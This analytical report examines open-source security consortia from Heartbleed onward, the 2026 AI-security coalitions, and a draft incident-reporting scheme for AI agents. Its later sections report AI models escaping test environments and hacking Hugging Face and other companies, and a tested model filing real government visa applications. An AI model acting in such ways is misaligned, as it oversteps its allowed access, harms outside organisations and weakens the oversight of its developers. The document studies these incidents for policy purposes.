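Companies and a government agency handled the first days of Heartbleed unevenly. Google found the bug on 21 March 2014 and patched its own servers that day, but told the OpenSSL team only on 1 April. Cloudflare had learned of it on 31 March. Finland's cyber security centre, which had heard about the bug from Codenomicon, told OpenSSL on 7 April, and the team released the fix the same day. The developers of several versions of Linux had less than a day's warning, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. If the CII had existed then, it could have helped by agreeing on a fairer order of notification.

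OpenSSF existed when Log4Shell was disclosed, but it does not appear to have a part in the Board's account of the response. Apache's volunteers wrote the fixes, releasing four upgrades in less than three weeks as researchers found further flaws. CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with the problem within two weeks, ran chat channels with companies, and published a list of affected products that outside researchers helped compile. The Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action against companies that did nothing.

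Representatives of organisations that already used software bills of materials told the Board that these had not helped them find vulnerable copies of Log4j. OpenSSF's plan later gave software bills of materials their own stream. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response to Log4j, roughly a year's work for 16 people.

For xz, Freund worked with Linux distributions' security teams, and CISA told users to return to an older version. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency's earlier efforts to connect agencies with open-source developers had helped in this crisis. Two weeks after the discovery, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js and other JavaScript projects, published a joint warning. OpenJS had received a series of suspicious emails urging it to make an unknown person a maintainer of a popular project, and had refused.

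GitHub removed the malicious npm packages and then tightened its publishing rules. Maintainers and commercial security firms spotted most of the attacks. Consortium money made a more visible contribution at PyPI, though it helped with the response to an attack rather than with prevention. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, an image-recognition package. Seth Larson, whose salary Alpha-Omega was paying, wrote the registry's analysis of how they had done it, and his evidence included the public log of OpenSSF's signing service.

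### Crises that never happened

A list of crises leaves out any that the consortia prevented, for example through an audit that removed a flaw before it could become the next Log4Shell. The eight failures therefore can't prove that the consortia failed.

For the same reason, the absence of funded projects from the list can't prove that funding worked. Suppose the consortia had funded or audited one in twenty of the projects capable of causing a crisis, and that this help had no effect. The chance that all eight crises would still strike other projects is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%. That chance would fall below 5% only after 59 crises in a row on other projects, or 14 if the consortia had covered one in five. Crises of this size come once or twice a year, so there won't be enough of them to settle the question soon.

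Some evidence of prevention is visible, though. The emails to OpenJS may have been an attempt to repeat the xz attack, although nobody has established who sent them. The changes in attackers' methods are stronger evidence. Thieves phished for one-time codes, infected a maintainer's computer and hunted for the keys of automated workflows, probably because two-factor login meant that a stolen password was no longer enough. But GitHub and PyPI were mostly responsible for the login rules, and a shift in methods doesn't prove that total harm fell.

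Successful attacks can stay hidden, just as prevented crises do. Freund found the xz backdoor by investigating a half-second delay, which a more careful attacker might have avoided. Anyone who discovered the decades-old flaws in OpenSSL before AISLE's system did could have tried to exploit them. Even for Log4j, the Board had only patchy data on attacks. It concluded that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. A dangerous flaw may therefore cause less harm than people fear, which lowers the likely benefit when a consortium prevents a crisis.

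Better records of near misses would make it easier to test the claim that the consortia prevented crises. Alpha-Omega could, for example, publish which of the flaws its grantees fixed were easy to exploit from outside and how many users had the faulty code. The Board recommended in 2022 that the government examine a national system for reporting cyber safety incidents. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

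## The coalitions formed around AI agents in 2026

Between April and July 2026, companies, standards groups and the US government set up at least seven bodies to protect software from AI-assisted attackers or to make AI agents safer. Five mainly responded to a surge in vulnerability reports from people using AI tools. Nvidia launched another, the Open Secure AI Alliance, days after AI models from OpenAI broke into a different company's systems. MOSAIC came before both the surge and the break-in. OWASP, the SANS Institute, the US standards agency NIST and four other groups formed it on 21 April to coordinate their separate guidance on AI security, according to the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026).

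### From junk reports to real flaws

Maintainers' first complaint about AI was that it produced junk. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty, which paid people who reported vulnerabilities, because low-quality AI reports were overwhelming the project. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) traces such complaints back to at least spring 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their coding agents.

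Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Poireault that the reports became good in spring 2026. He linked the change to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations received under Project Glasswing, and to two similar OpenAI programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Stenberg also changed his mind in favour of AI tools. The change in the reports was probably more gradual than Robinson's dates suggest, since OpenSSL had already fixed a dozen real flaws in January that AISLE's system found.

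Good reports take more work than bad ones, because a maintainer can delete a junk report once they recognise it, but a real flaw needs a fix, a test and a new release. In August OpenSSL's team told Poireault that its security inbox had gone from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, or more than three every working day. Most of these probably didn't lead to a separate published vulnerability, because OpenSSL published only about 70 in the whole year up to November, but someone still had to read them all.

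Many of the reports were also duplicates. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. If ten companies run the same model on a library and each finds the same 30 flaws, the maintainers get 300 reports. A clearing house that collects the reports first can merge them into 30. Three clearing houses that don't share their lists could still send 90, which is a reason to worry about how many bodies took on this work.

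### Five responses to the flood

| Body | Launch | Who runs it | Promised work | Known results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | May | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | Securing the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use | Digitally signed patches; apparently no public total |
| Athena | Mid-June | Chainguard, with two dozen companies | Merging duplicate reports, sending them on in batches and preparing patches | Over 20,000 findings and 2,000 patches across 500 projects, all by late June |
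| Akrites | End of June | Linux Foundation, with backers such as Cisco and Citi | A shared emergency response team and one standard process for disclosing flaws | Apparently no public count of flaws handled |
| OSERA | June | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector | Making the open-source software used by large organisations more resilient | Apparently no public count of flaws handled |
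| Gold Eagle | July | US government, including CISA, the Treasury and the Department of Defense | A clearing house for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure | Clearing house still to come in early September |

Lightwell has by far the largest known budget, a $5 billion commitment. Red Hat can recover some of that from customers who pay for support, so free riders are less of a problem for it than they would be for a charity. But its engineers start from the software those customers run. Máirín Duffy of Red Hat told Poireault that Lightwell's mission was to meet enterprise customers' needs where their package versions were at risk. Volunteers benefit only if Red Hat also sends them fixes that work in their current versions.

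Gold Eagle, by contrast, appears to have little or no new money, since the White House said it would rely on the federal government's existing authorities and resources. That matters because CISA, one of the agencies involved, had lost most of its open-source specialists by 2025. At least part of what companies gave Akrites was expertise. According to the Linux Foundation, Cisco promised its security knowledge and Citi promised to help build a common framework.

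Athena is the only one of the five with substantial published figures, which come from SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). They are hard to credit to the coalition because Chainguard had unveiled Athena only about two weeks earlier. Most of the work probably came before that, perhaps from Chainguard alone. The ratio of one patch to every ten findings is not necessarily poor, since the findings include duplicates and one patch can fix several of them. It would be more useful to know how many of the 2,000 patches maintainers had accepted and released.

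Athena also plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before it discloses their flaws. Users of those versions will be safe sooner, but anyone who obtains one can compare it with the ordinary version and work out what changed. An unreleased fix may have revealed Log4Shell in much the same way. The plan also suits Chainguard's business, which sells hardened open-source software, but there is real demand for it. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix".

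The only hint of whether these bodies had relieved maintainers is OpenSSL's figure of 70 messages a month. It dates from about two months after Athena and Akrites started, which is too early to count against them. New flaws will probably keep appearing. In November, OpenSSF (2026) published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI and promoted a survey in which 58% of teams said they shipped code faster than security reviews could keep up.

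### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face was one of several organisations the models hacked, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, the week after the break-in became public. The founders cited the break-in but didn't say it was why they had formed the Alliance. In the launch post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia called the break-in "a clear reminder" that defenders need open AI tools. Nvidia began the post with the first problem, vulnerabilities in open-source code, and said the Alliance would build on Akrites and OpenSSF.

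A dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run, was probably at least as important. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best closed ones, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions on such models. On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter in support of open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The Alliance followed on Monday. Dozens of companies rarely agree on a joint body within a few days, so some of its founders must already have been talking, and the break-in gave them an example to support what they already believed.

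### Who joined, and who stayed out

The Alliance had 37 partners at launch, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. By 4 August it had more than 120, among them Amazon and Visa, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Several members, including Mistral and Grok's maker SpaceXAI, train large models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing at launch. The longer list that Nvidia published later omits all three, as well as Meta and Chainguard. Google has an indirect link through Wiz, a security company that joined and that Google agreed to buy in 2025. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside the alliance in September.

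Dislike of open weights can't explain all the absences, because Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend after holding back at first. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, found no clear reason for their absence from the Alliance. The companies had been willing to work with Nvidia on security before. All three were founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024, along with Nvidia and Microsoft (Campus Technology, *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group*, 2024). They were also among the donors of March's $12.5 million for open-source security.

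Anthropic is the only company whose reason for staying out has been reported. The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* reported that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had stayed out of the Alliance because of concern about the abuse of open-weight models. Axios linked the same views to Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter. Those views could explain either decision, since Nvidia was behind both the Alliance and the letter, and the Alliance also campaigns for open models.

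### Moving to the Linux Foundation

Nvidia led the Alliance at first, which gave rival companies a reason to be wary. It sells most of the chips that AI models run on, so it gains when more companies run their own models. On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, Nvidia handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) noted that the foundation had been a partner from the start, and that its stated role was to provide neutral ground for competitors. The Linux Foundation formally announced the move on 14 September.

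The move put the Alliance in the same organisation as OpenSSF, Akrites and OSERA. That should make it easier for them to share lists of reported flaws and avoid the duplicate problem, although Athena, Lightwell and Gold Eagle are outside it. None of the three missing AI companies seems to have joined since. If Nvidia's control had been their main objection, the move should have brought them in, but three months may be too short a time to tell.

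The Alliance has apparently not announced a central budget. Its members contribute software instead, some of it new and some of it older. At launch, Nvidia released NOOA, a framework for building agents that are easier to test and trace. On 4 August Mistral released Shieldstral, which classifies content as safe or unsafe. Uber published the main parts of the system it uses to monitor more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. But Nvidia's list of contributions also included PyRIT, a testing kit that Microsoft had released in 2024, and Cedar, a permissions language that Amazon had released publicly in 2023.

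Older tools like these are useful, but they are weak evidence of what the Alliance has added. The newer releases might have come out anyway, since most of these companies regularly publish open-source software. Better evidence would be tools from different members that work together because of the Alliance. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, promises a shared set of defences covering every part of an agent, from the model to the controls that stop it and undo its actions. Members had published many parts by December, but apparently no complete set.

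### The argument for open models

The Alliance's main argument is that defenders need AI they control. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in, the safety filters on commercial US models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

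This is a good example of the problem, though other solutions exist. A company that sells a closed model can check who its customers are and switch off the filters for trusted defenders, which is roughly what OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was meant to do. Running a model locally still helps in an emergency because nobody has to wait for approval and the victim's records, which may include passwords and keys, never leave its machines. Neither advantage would have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI was testing its models internally at the time and failed to contain and monitor them. Open weights don't address that failure.

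The Linux Foundation argued in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that outsiders can examine an open model for faults, that no single supplier's failure can disable everyone, and that transparency has repeatedly proved safer than secrecy in software. The comparison with software is only partly sound. A programmer can read source code and notice a missing check on the length of a message, as in Heartbleed, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can read only a little of what they do. Open weights still have real advantages, because people can run the model as often as they like, test it without a supplier's permission and retrain it.

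The foundation admitted that the main drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the developer can no longer control them, and that modified copies are difficult to trace. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 pressed this point in Muncaster's article, saying that thousands of open models can already run on local machines, where their owners can remove any safety controls. Nvidia replied that attackers can misuse closed models too, and that the answer is to combine openness with safeguards, testing and rules against misuse. It also argued that security depends as much on an agent's permissions, logs and other surrounding software as on the model.

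That is a good reply for a bank that wants to restrict its own agents, but it doesn't answer Moody, whose attacker controls the surrounding software as well as the model. The remaining question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same capable model. Amodei rejected the claim that open weights necessarily favour defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He opposed banning open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on companies that train models on the outputs of more advanced ones at industrial scale.

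Testing before release matters more for open weights than for closed models, because a developer can withdraw or correct a closed model later. Nvidia also asked for "rigorous evaluation", so the two sides are closer than the dispute over membership suggests, but they differ over whether governments should require evaluation. Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells chips, and each company's position suits its business.

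### SAFE, a reporting system for agents

The Alliance's most specific proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote a draft, which the Linux Foundation opened to public comment on 4 August, according to its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

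Members would report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it shouldn't. They would also report some near misses. They would keep records of the agent's prompts, tool use and permissions so that investigators could reconstruct what happened. Under the draft, a company with good intentions would still have to report, for example if it thought its agent was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive gave the main deadlines.

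- Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it.
- They would report on their repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings to prevent them. The draft proposes independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as observers.

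Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and reads the recorders. Pilots have a strong motive to report to NASA because the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE offers no such protection, so a company's frank account could be used against it in court.

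Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, said there had been "very little pushback", and the Alliance expects security teams' habit of sharing threat information to be enough. But those teams mostly share information about attacks by outsiders. An agent's escape from its test environment is the developer's own failure, which is more embarrassing and more likely to bring a lawsuit, so companies will probably be slower to share it.

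*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommended trying out legal protection for early and candid reports. It agreed with SAFE on near misses and preserving data, but also called for independent investigations of serious incidents. It described the investigations of the Hugging Face break-in and similar cases as limited and voluntary, and said they had left important questions open.

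Before SAFE appeared, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, had criticized the Alliance, telling Muncaster that the major model developers needed to take part and that the industry needed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope. SAFE doesn't set liability rules, because its founders chose to focus on learning instead of blame. That is reasonable for a reporting system, but it leaves liability to courts and legislators. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills, suspected that many such initiatives were trying to set standards before governments could. According to its draft, SAFE respects existing legal duties, but those duties are fairly weak.

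| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Does it cover the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Voluntary draft | Four business days for the first report | Yes, if OpenAI had been a member |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | In effect from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, since they define incidents in much the same way |
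| EU AI Act | In force | Without undue delay | Disputed |

SAFE's definition would have covered more than those in the American state laws. The legal details come from GovAI and from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which concluded that no break-out so far had clearly met the state laws' threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in, but the office considered the information insufficient and opened an investigation.

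### Later incidents and the White House

Incidents revealed in the autumn showed how much SAFE would depend on the companies that had stayed out. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before writing to a general government inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI's delay seems inconsistent with SAFE's requirement to tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and Google took longer than the 30 days SAFE would normally allow for a public account.

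Anthropic was more forthcoming, though also late. A model it was testing had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October after reporting the episode to the government. The State Department processed none of the applications. SAFE's definition might not cover this case, because the form was open to the public and the model didn't break into anything.

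The AI companies accepted commitments from the White House that they had not sought from the Alliance. In late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord brought Nvidia together with the companies missing from its own coalition. In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents with their models at once, although no federal law clearly requires this. The force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches to federal officials. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

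Michael's system could make SAFE less necessary, since the companies with the most capable models would already be reporting to federal officials. But if both worked as planned, Michael's system would inform officials of an incident, while SAFE would show competitors running similar agents how to avoid it. SAFE had apparently not got beyond a draft by early December, so it had no incidents to learn from.

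## How far the open-source record applies to AI coalitions

Of the 2026 coalitions, Athena, Akrites, Lightwell, OSERA and Gold Eagle deal with flaws in open-source code, or plan to. They depend on the same maintainers, registries and slow updates as the CII and OpenSSF did, so the experience since 2014 applies to them almost directly. The Open Secure AI Alliance also wants to make AI agents safer. The open-source record is a much weaker guide to that work, because an agent that breaks into somebody else's server is a different problem from a bug in a library.

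### Who can make the fix

Volunteers had to write the fix for Log4j, and then thousands of other developers had to adopt it. By contrast, a few companies build the most capable AI models and employ the people who can change them. When OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, OpenAI could repair the environment without asking anyone. The developer of a closed model can also correct it for every customer at once, on its own servers.

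A fix is less certain to work on a model. Apache's developers could remove the feature that caused Log4Shell, but a model has no faulty line to delete. Its developer can retrain it, which usually makes the bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. The developer can also restrict what an agent running on the model can reach, which is more dependable but makes the agent less useful. Companies that deploy agents have to do much of this restricting, since they decide which files, passwords and networks an agent may use. Open-weight models resemble Log4j more closely, because anyone can keep running an old copy.

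Companies created the consortia to jointly fund work that none of them would pay for alone. Containing AI models is different because a developer that improves its own test environment makes it safer whatever its competitors do. A coalition can still share tools and lessons, but OpenAI's failure had little to do with a lack of shared funding.

### Who bears the harm

Heartbleed hurt the companies that later paid for the CII, so supporting OpenSSL was partly self-protection. In the agent incidents of 2026, most of the harm fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare scheme and the three companies that Gemini hacked. These outsiders have strong reasons to want safer agents but do not control the models.

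Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders, such as pollution, an externality. Some of the cost returns to the developer through lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation. For agents, the share that returns probably matters more than the size of a coalition's budget.

### Whether anyone can measure a baseline

Scorecard is a crude tool, but it applies the same checks to a large set of public repositories every week. There is no equivalent for AI agents. Information about their permissions, logs and failures stays inside the companies that run them, and developers mostly test their own models on scenarios they choose. These tests don't show how often deployed agents go wrong.

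SAFE, the Alliance's proposed reporting system, would collect incidents, but comparing companies also requires knowing how much each one uses its agents. If one company reports ten incidents in a year with 73 million agent sessions, roughly Uber's current volume, and another reports two in a year with one million sessions, the second company's incident rate is about 15 times as high. Companies that search their logs carefully will also report more incidents, as OpenSSL's flaw count rose when people started looking.

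### Whether one rule could bind everyone

GitHub and PyPI were able to require stronger login security because developers had to go through them. No single service has that position for AI agents. The developer of a closed model can impose rules on its own customers. For open-weight models, Hugging Face is the nearest thing to a package registry, and it could refuse to host a model without a safety report. But developers could publish elsewhere, and the rule wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

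Suppliers of computing power have more leverage. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Alliance, and in principle they could refuse to serve AI developers that ignored its rules, but a joint refusal would probably bring an antitrust case. Antitrust law often limits how far an industry body can punish companies, as King and Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry.

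Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have stayed out of the Alliance, are planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight and modeled SAFA on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can bind almost every broker because US law requires them to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The companies intend to launch SAFA without government oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without a law requiring membership, developers could decline to join.

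### Who belongs, and what is scarce

The most detailed account of SAFA is a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself, because a US government centre already does some. They expected to leave Meta and the developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

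The plan would therefore cover the companies whose models caused the best-known incidents, while the Alliance doesn't. The Alliance includes many makers of security tools and a victim, Hugging Face. If the two bodies don't share incident reports, each will lack information that the other has. The open-source consortia had a milder version of this problem. Maintainers as a group had no seat on OpenSSF's board, but they generally welcomed money and help.

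The AI companies aren't short of money. Lightwell's $5 billion commitment alone is about 900 times what the CII raised. But the companies have been less willing to disclose failures promptly or accept outside control. In August OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in calling for collective action on AI-enabled attacks, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*, but signing a statement requires very little of a company. According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, which stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the company that founded the Alliance, publicly opposed it.

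### Three consortia that amount to one case

The CII, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega are too closely related to count as three separate tests of whether consortia work. OpenSSF grew out of the CII, and Alpha-Omega out of OpenSSF, all under the same foundation and with backing from Google and Microsoft. If a shared habit, such as choosing projects by popularity, caused one of them to miss a problem, the others probably missed it too.

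Statisticians have a rough formula for how much independent information related cases provide:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With three cases and a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the formula gives 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.2 independent cases. Akrites, OSERA and the Alliance are now at the Linux Foundation too. That makes the foundation's past record more relevant to them, but it also means their results won't be independent evidence.

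Researchers have closely studied two joint safety bodies that other industries formed after disasters. Both tried to control their members' conduct. The open-source consortia hardly attempted this, but a coalition for agent safety would have to.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of inspectors to examine each plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews by 2010, an average of over 16 per plant.

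INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. But chief executives worried about the risks of such reports, and the writers softened their wording. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, which made it easier to be frank. It still used shame at an annual meeting, where its president showed all the chief executives how each company had scored, from one to five. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment".

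INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can put pressure on the people who run one. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, its inspectors found managers unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive changed little. INPO then formed a panel from the industry, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push the top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out the reforms.

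The government backed up INPO's efforts through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a reactor. INPO twice gave the NRC an assessment of a plant, according to King and Lenox, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, argued that insurance added pressure, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act, plant owners also share the cost of a large accident at any owner's reactor.

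Even without that law, each company depended on the others' safety. Power companies could replace nuclear electricity with coal or gas, so another accident might have led the public to reject every reactor. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, takes its title from a chief executive's remark that each plant owner was "a hostage of every other".

US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and over 90% of the time in the three years to 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Unplanned shutdowns, a better sign of safety than running time, also became rarer, and risk fell most at the plants that had been worst before the accident.

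Rees considered INPO a success, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement it caused. Taylor and Wolak listed other explanations, including changes at the NRC, mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and pricing schemes that paid owners more when their reactors ran more. Researchers had no comparison group of plants outside INPO, the same problem that limits Walden's study of OpenSSL. INPO also didn't prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, after more than twenty years of its reviews, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

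### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the chemical industry fell, and in 1989 its US trade association started Responsible Care. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices. Companies had to work on reducing waste, for instance, but each chose its own target. They also graded themselves in reports signed by their chief executives. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not done so.

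King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Their data were unusually good because federal law had required plants to report toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the association. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than the rest of the industry.

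From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter model that allowed for any fixed differences between companies, but that model was a weak test because it relied only on the few companies that joined or left in those years. Another analysis included the years before the programme, when members and non-members had been improving at about the same rate. After 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, and members' only about 2 points faster. This gap remained in the stricter model.

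These results don't prove that the programme made members worse. The industry's total emissions fell by almost half over the period, and King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. But a later paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme.

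The same two researchers found that the programme reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%, though a second method gave only 0.66. Both estimates are in the opposite direction to the result for pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most pollution harms other people.

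### Why audits without penalties changed little

Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, its association had been losing credibility, and a government report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that the new audits had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

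A simple model of a company's incentives fits all these results. A company that considers only its own costs will follow a safety rule if

$$b + qP > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of following the rule, $b$ is what the company itself gains from doing so, $q$ is the chance that someone catches it breaking the rule, and $P$ is the penalty. Say the rule costs $1 million and saves the company $300,000. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $3.5 million. If there is no penalty, raising the chance of detection to 100% makes no difference.

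Certification raised $q$ but left $P$ close to zero, so the model predicts little change in pollution. Preventing accidents has a large $b$, so companies had a reason to do it before any auditor came. INPO had inspectors to raise $q$, and the NRC gave it a large $P$. Certification may also have had little effect on pollution because the certificates set no limit on emissions and showed only that a company had a management system. Auditors who measured emissions might have had more effect.

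Claims Journal attributed INPO's success to private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, not to penalties. Those features probably mattered, but the chemical association also held meetings of chief executives and relied on embarrassing the laggards. Without inspectors, it had trouble identifying them. King and Lenox concluded that a programme like Responsible Care may need penalties from informed outsiders. However, INPO also had fewer members, who competed less with each other, and two industries are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

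The table compares how the bodies check and punish their members.

| Body | Who checks members | What can happen to a poor performer | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its own inspectors | Low score before other chief executives; pressure to replace managers | The NRC can shut the plant |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members themselves, with optional peer review from 1996 | Gentle pressure; expulsion in theory | Ordinary environmental law |
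| Responsible Care since 2005 | Outside auditors | Loss of certification | Ordinary environmental law |
| SAFE (draft) | Members report their own incidents | No penalty | Agencies could observe |
| SAFA (plan) | Outside testers and accredited auditors | Undecided | No oversight planned |

SAFE most resembles the early version of Responsible Care. SAFA could have much better auditors, but unless its founders add penalties, it may repeat the disappointing results of certification. Harm from agents also resembles pollution more than factory accidents, because most victims are outside the company, so the developer's own gain from preventing a break-in may be too small to make up for the lack of penalties.

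### Reasons to expect better results

AI coalitions have some advantages over all the earlier bodies. Few companies can build the most capable models, and small groups cooperate more easily. In a small group, one company may care enough about the result to pay for it even if the others don't.

AI can also do some of the work that the open-source consortia could not get done. Alpha-Omega's scans produced reports that volunteers had no time to handle, while newer tools, such as the one Google now uses with OSS-Fuzz, can write patches too. Someone still has to review and release the patches, so the gain depends on how much maintainers can trust them. These tools help much less when an agent misuses a password, since there may be no faulty code to repair.

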